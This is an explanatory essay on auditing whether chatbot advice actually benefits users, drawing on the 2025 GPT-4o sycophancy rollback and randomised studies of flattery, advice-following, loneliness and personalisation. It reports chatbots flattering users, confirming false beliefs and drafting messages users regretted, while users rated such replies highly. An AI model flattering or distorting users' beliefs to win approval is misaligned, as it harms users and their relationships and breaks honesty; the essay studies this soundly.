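The sister cannot rate the message she receives, but an auditor could ask her about it three months later. An auditor here is anyone, inside or outside the company, who tests the finished chatbot on real users. The auditor wants to know whether people approve of the chatbot without benefiting from it.

To check this, she measures approval at the end of the conversation, for instance by the thumbs-up. She measures benefit later and in a different way, so that she does not just collect the same person's opinion of the chatbot again. She also takes the later measurement for similar people who did not use the chatbot, because many quarrels end without anyone's advice.

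Suppose 1,000 women have just quarrelled with their sisters, and the auditor picks 500 of them at random to talk to the chatbot. Of these, 80 per cent give it a thumbs-up, and three months later 60 per cent of their sisters say that the two are on speaking terms. If 60 per cent of the other women's sisters say the same, the advice made no difference on average, and if 68 per cent do, it did harm, even though most of the women who received it approved.

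### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Sycophancy is the usual term for excessive agreement or flattery by a chatbot.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI released them all at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

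Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good results against the testers' vague impression, and it released the update. The randomised comparison may have measured approval accurately, but users tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

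OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy to its launch tests, take testers' impressions more seriously, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when users seem to like the model. It also admitted it had not paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These changes should help OpenAI notice flattery before a release, but it would have to contact users again later to learn how the advice affected them.

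### Advice that people follow

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did contact people again in its study *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). The study recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

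The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem from their chosen topic, and the model's instructions varied across these groups in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

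At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice (77.7 per cent when the model had their personal details and 73.6 per cent when it did not). The stakes hardly affected whether people followed the advice, since more than 60 per cent did so even when a grading program had classed it as high-stakes. Of the people who had discussed hobbies, 59.5 per cent followed GPT-4o's suggestions.

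The researchers combined ten questionnaires, covering topics from anxiety and sleep to social life, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. So the advice had little or no lasting effect on the score compared with a chat about hobbies.

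People who followed GPT-4o's advice on their problems said it had made them feel better, by about one point more on a five-point scale than people who didn't follow it, and their well-being scores also improved more. People who followed its suggestions about hobbies, such as gardening or guitar practice, showed the same pattern. Without this hobby group, the trial would have seemed to show that GPT-4o's advice on people's problems helped them. But acting on any suggestion may do people good, or people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better anyway.

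Averages can hide harm to a minority, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted people whose answers crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got clearly worse. Roughly 6 to 8 per cent of each group did, with no sign of a difference between the advice and hobbies groups.

The hobby group also used GPT-4o, so the trial cannot show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. Each participant had only one conversation, all with the same model, and most had fairly minor problems. A safety program replaced messages it flagged as harmful, about one in a thousand. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice.

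The well-being score can also miss specific benefits. If GPT-4o helped a participant write a better job application, she benefited, but a score that includes her sleep and social life might not change. The auditor could ask about the problem itself, such as whether she got an interview. The trial weakens the claim that such conversations improve people's lives overall, but it doesn't show whether they solve particular problems.

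### Conversations that people liked

A company cannot run a trial for every kind of conversation, but it can examine the conversations its users already have. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models graded the transcripts and summarised groups of similar conversations.

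Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The chatbot could distort the woman's beliefs by telling her confidently that her sister was a narcissist. It could distort her value judgments if she let it decide which sister was right, and her actions if it wrote her messages and she sent them unchanged. The researchers measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user's values are or what she did after closing the app.

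Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. A few users wrote things that showed the distortion had happened. For example, some said they had sent a message the chatbot drafted and immediately regretted it.

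To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the grading model found | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
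| Signs that the user had made value judgments or acted against her own values | Much lower |

This pattern suggests that users give lower ratings for a harm only once they have noticed it. Someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her thinks the chatbot has helped her see the truth. Most users in such cases kept their beliefs. For the same reason, the woman might give the highest rating to the conversation that convinced her that her sister had never loved her.

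The low ratings in the last row, though, partly result from how the graders identified distorted actions. They often relied on the user's expressed regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The researchers could not look for harmful actions that users never regretted, or regretted without returning to say so.

The high ratings do not show that distortion causes approval either. Only some users rate their conversations, and they may not be representative. Suppose half of users are pleased, whether or not the chatbot flattered them. If 20 per cent of pleased users and 5 per cent of displeased users rate flattering conversations, 80 per cent of those ratings will be positive. If 10 per cent of each group rate ordinary conversations, only 50 per cent of those ratings will be positive. Flattering conversations will then look far more popular, even though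 users like both kinds equally.

We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People may have been grateful for help with a message to an ex-partner, whether or not the reply left them room to think. Sharma and colleagues considered whether the topic of conversation explained the ratings, but found consistent patterns across topics. They also acknowledged that some people may want to defer to someone else.

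The results of a further test were less worrying. The researchers wrote 360 requests that invited a distorting reply, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best answer. The share of distorting replies among those picked changed little as the model chose from more answers. At least on these artificial requests, the reward model neither favoured distorting replies nor penalised them.

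### Experiments on flattery

Experimenters can avoid bias from who rates which responses by deciding at random who gets a flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of the experiments in detail.

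In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as readily as commercial models do, and half got one that did not. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or make amends, and how good the chatbot's replies were.

| Rating | Flattering chatbot compared with the other |
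|---|---|
| How right they had been | About 1.0 point higher (25 per cent) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | About 0.5 points lower (10 per cent) |
| Quality of the replies | About 0.5 points higher (9 per cent) |

Approval and willingness to make up moved in opposite directions here, and because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference between the chatbots must have caused this. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may explain the effect. A chatbot like this might comfort the woman for an entire conversation and hardly mention her sister.

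The experiment measured people's intentions straight after the conversation. Nobody checked later whether they had apologised, and nobody asked the other person. People who were in the right may also have had good reason not to apologise. This worry applies less to the preprint's other experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in quarrels where online readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The effects on repair and on feeling right were larger in that experiment.

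Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The three chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because uncritical support could do the most harm in those cases.

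By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, and felt no less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points among users of the neutral one. The researchers suggest that people find others in their lives less satisfying when they can feel almost as well understood by a machine without any effort.

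An auditor who tracked only mood would have missed this, because the flattering chatbot's users reported much the same emotional well-being over the three weeks as other chatbot users. However, satisfaction with social life was one of many outcomes, and the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory. They measured it in regular surveys during the three weeks, while the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The result therefore shows that flattery left users less satisfied than neutral conversation did, but not that they ended up less satisfied than people who used no chatbot.

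The neutral chatbot may also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues did not find an effect that earlier work might suggest. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In the imagined quarrels of Cheng and colleagues, flattery was instead compared with a reply that agreed with the readers who thought the writer was wrong. Part of the difference they found could come from the criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from the flattery. This distinction matters to a company deciding whether to tone down its chatbot.

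Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This is discouraging for the proposal that users protect themselves by choosing a coach over a concierge, although participants had three exchanges with each style and were not told how the styles differed.

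### Loneliness, long use and personal details

Some people do benefit from companion chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people felt less lonely after talking to one. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching online videos. In a week-long study, the conversations continued to reduce loneliness. Whether people felt heard seemed to matter most.

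Feeling less lonely is a benefit on any theory that counts how people feel, so an auditor should not dismiss it as a trick. But these studies measured loneliness close in time to the conversations, so they cannot show whether a chatbot that makes someone less lonely every evening also leaves her with fewer friends after a year.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

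At first, people who used the chatbot's voices seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who used text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable.

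The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the last finding has at least two explanations. Long conversations may make people lonely, or people who are already lonely may talk to the chatbot for longer. Everyone in the trial also used the chatbot, so the results can't show whether four weeks of moderate use is better or worse than none. To separate the explanations, an auditor could set a random daily limit on each participant's use and compare people with different limits.

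Chatbots that remember their users might have stronger effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice once a day for five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a questionnaire for another, and no information about them for a third.

With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful. Neither kind of personalisation made a clear difference to how close people felt, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Coming back day after day seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

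After the five days, people whose chatbot had a memory or no personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before, while people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not. The difference between the profile group and the group with no personalisation was statistically clear only for experts. The declines are consistent with the worry about flattering chatbots, but every group used a chatbot. People sometimes answer the same questions differently within a week for no important reason, and only a group of non-users could show how much of the change came from that.

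After the first session of the trial, both personalised groups were less inclined to accept the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may recoil from a machine that seems to know them too soon, but the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember in that session. Both personalised chatbots had received the same instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers note that this difference from the non-personalised chatbot may explain the result. An auditor who changes one feature of a chatbot should check that the instructions have not changed it in other ways.

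### Testing what people have understood

Most of these outcomes are feelings or opinions, which people have to report themselves. Understanding is also an inner state, but people can demonstrate it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested the understanding of 52 software developers who were learning to use an unfamiliar programming library. Only half could ask an AI assistant for help. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without assistance.

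The developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Those with the assistant had finished the programming task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

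The study is small, and participants took the quiz right after the task, so the results don't show who would have known more a month later. But an auditor needs a randomly assigned comparison group without AI and a test that does not depend on what people think of the assistant, and the study has both. A company that counted only completed tasks would have missed the problem.

The auditor can try something similar with the quarrel. She separately asks the woman and her sister what the sister is upset about. Two people who don't know which women used the chatbot then judge how well the accounts match. If the chatbot has flattered the woman, she may say that she understands the quarrel better than ever and still score poorly. The sister may be unfair or may not want to say what hurt her, but her account is still evidence that didn't come from the chatbot.

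### Choices an auditor has to make

An auditor first has to decide which people to compare. The trials made this choice differently, and each choice limits what the trial can show.

| Trial | Amount of use | Comparison group | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation of 20 minutes | People who discussed hobbies with GPT-4o | The effect of using a chatbot at all |
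| Cheng and colleagues | One conversation or reply | People with a less flattering chatbot | Whether anyone later made up |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Users of neutral and challenging chatbots; people without one | Whether flattered users were less satisfied socially than non-users |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | People with another voice or type of conversation | Whether heavy use causes loneliness |
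| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations in five days | People with a chatbot that knew nothing about them | How much of the change over the week came from the chatbot |

A group without a chatbot is hard to maintain when anyone can open one on a telephone. Instead of forbidding it, the auditor can invite a random half of a large group to use the chatbot and compare everyone she invited with everyone she did not. Suppose the invitation raises the share who use it from 20 to 50 per cent, and raises the share of sisters on speaking terms from 60 to 63 per cent. Only 30 in 100 people changed their behaviour because of the invitation, so the effect on them is

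(63 − 60) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 10 percentage points.

This assumes that the invitation has no effect of its own. If it reminds women of the quarrel and some of them ring their sisters at once, the calculation counts those calls as an effect of the chatbot.

The number of people she needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

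n = 15.7 / d²

people. That is about 390 for a difference of 0.2, the size of the effect on social satisfaction, and 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. Invitations make this much worse. If only 30 in 100 people respond to them, an effect of 0.2 on those people becomes an average difference of 0.06, and the auditor needs about 4,400 people in each group.

A trial that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Akbulut and colleagues planned theirs to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed smaller effects of personalisation. A company with hundreds of millions of users has reason to care about these, because even a slight change in how satisfied people are with their friends would affect a great many friendships. When a difference is not significant, it helps to also report the range of effects that the data allow, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

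An auditor running such a trial has to choose both how long people use the chatbot and how long to wait afterwards before measuring the effects. The UK trial measured effects two to three weeks after a single conversation, which can show whether an effect lasts. The trial of flattering chatbots measured them at the end of three weeks of use, which can show whether an effect builds up. None of the trials lasted long enough to show what a year of nightly conversations does, and some changes to online platforms have had effects that reversed only after months.

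Companies often replace their models within months, so an auditor who waits two years for results will probably learn about a chatbot that no longer exists. The flattery trial, for example, ran in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The auditor can measure the same people after three weeks, six months and two years, and release each result as it comes. She can then use the relationship between the early and later results to predict the next model's later results from its early ones.

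Some people also drop out before later outcomes can be measured. In the flattery trial, 15.7 per cent of the chatbot users did not complete all their sessions, and 10 per cent of the group without a chatbot did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in drop-out between conditions, but their statistic seems to come from a comparison of only the three chatbot groups. They used partial answers in their analysis and assumed that the recorded data could account for why the rest were missing.

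Suppose the auditor loses the same shares of women, and 60 per cent of those who remain in each group are on speaking terms with their sisters. If none of the women who left the chatbot group are on speaking terms with theirs, the true share for that group is 0.843 × 60, or about 51 per cent. If all of them are, it is about 66 per cent. In the other group, the range is 54 to 64 per cent. The chatbot could therefore have lowered the share by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 12. These extremes are unlikely, but users who feel worse may be the ones who stop answering. To reduce the uncertainty, the auditor can pay people to finish the last survey even if they have stopped using the chatbot, and ask those who leave for a single short answer.

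The answers can be wrong, and a chatbot that changes what its users expect of other people may also change what they mean by a number on a scale. Comparing the answers with records can help. In the trial of personalised chatbots, people whose chatbot had a memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, but the number of personal facts in their messages grew faster over the five days. They may have told the chatbot more than they realised, or told it more facts that they did not consider intimate.

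The sister, a friend or a test can supply evidence that does not depend on the woman's opinion of the chatbot. The auditor needs the sister's consent, and sisters who agree may be the ones already close to making peace. Simulated consequences can help during training, but they cannot replace this evidence because they are predictions, and the auditor wants to find out whether such predictions came true.

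An auditor who uses several sources will often get mixed results. The woman may be happier and the sister more hurt, though the two are still on speaking terms. If the auditor tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, she still has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference, which a company could then publicize. She should therefore publish, before the first conversation, which outcomes will count as benefit and how much harm to the sister would outweigh a gain for the woman.
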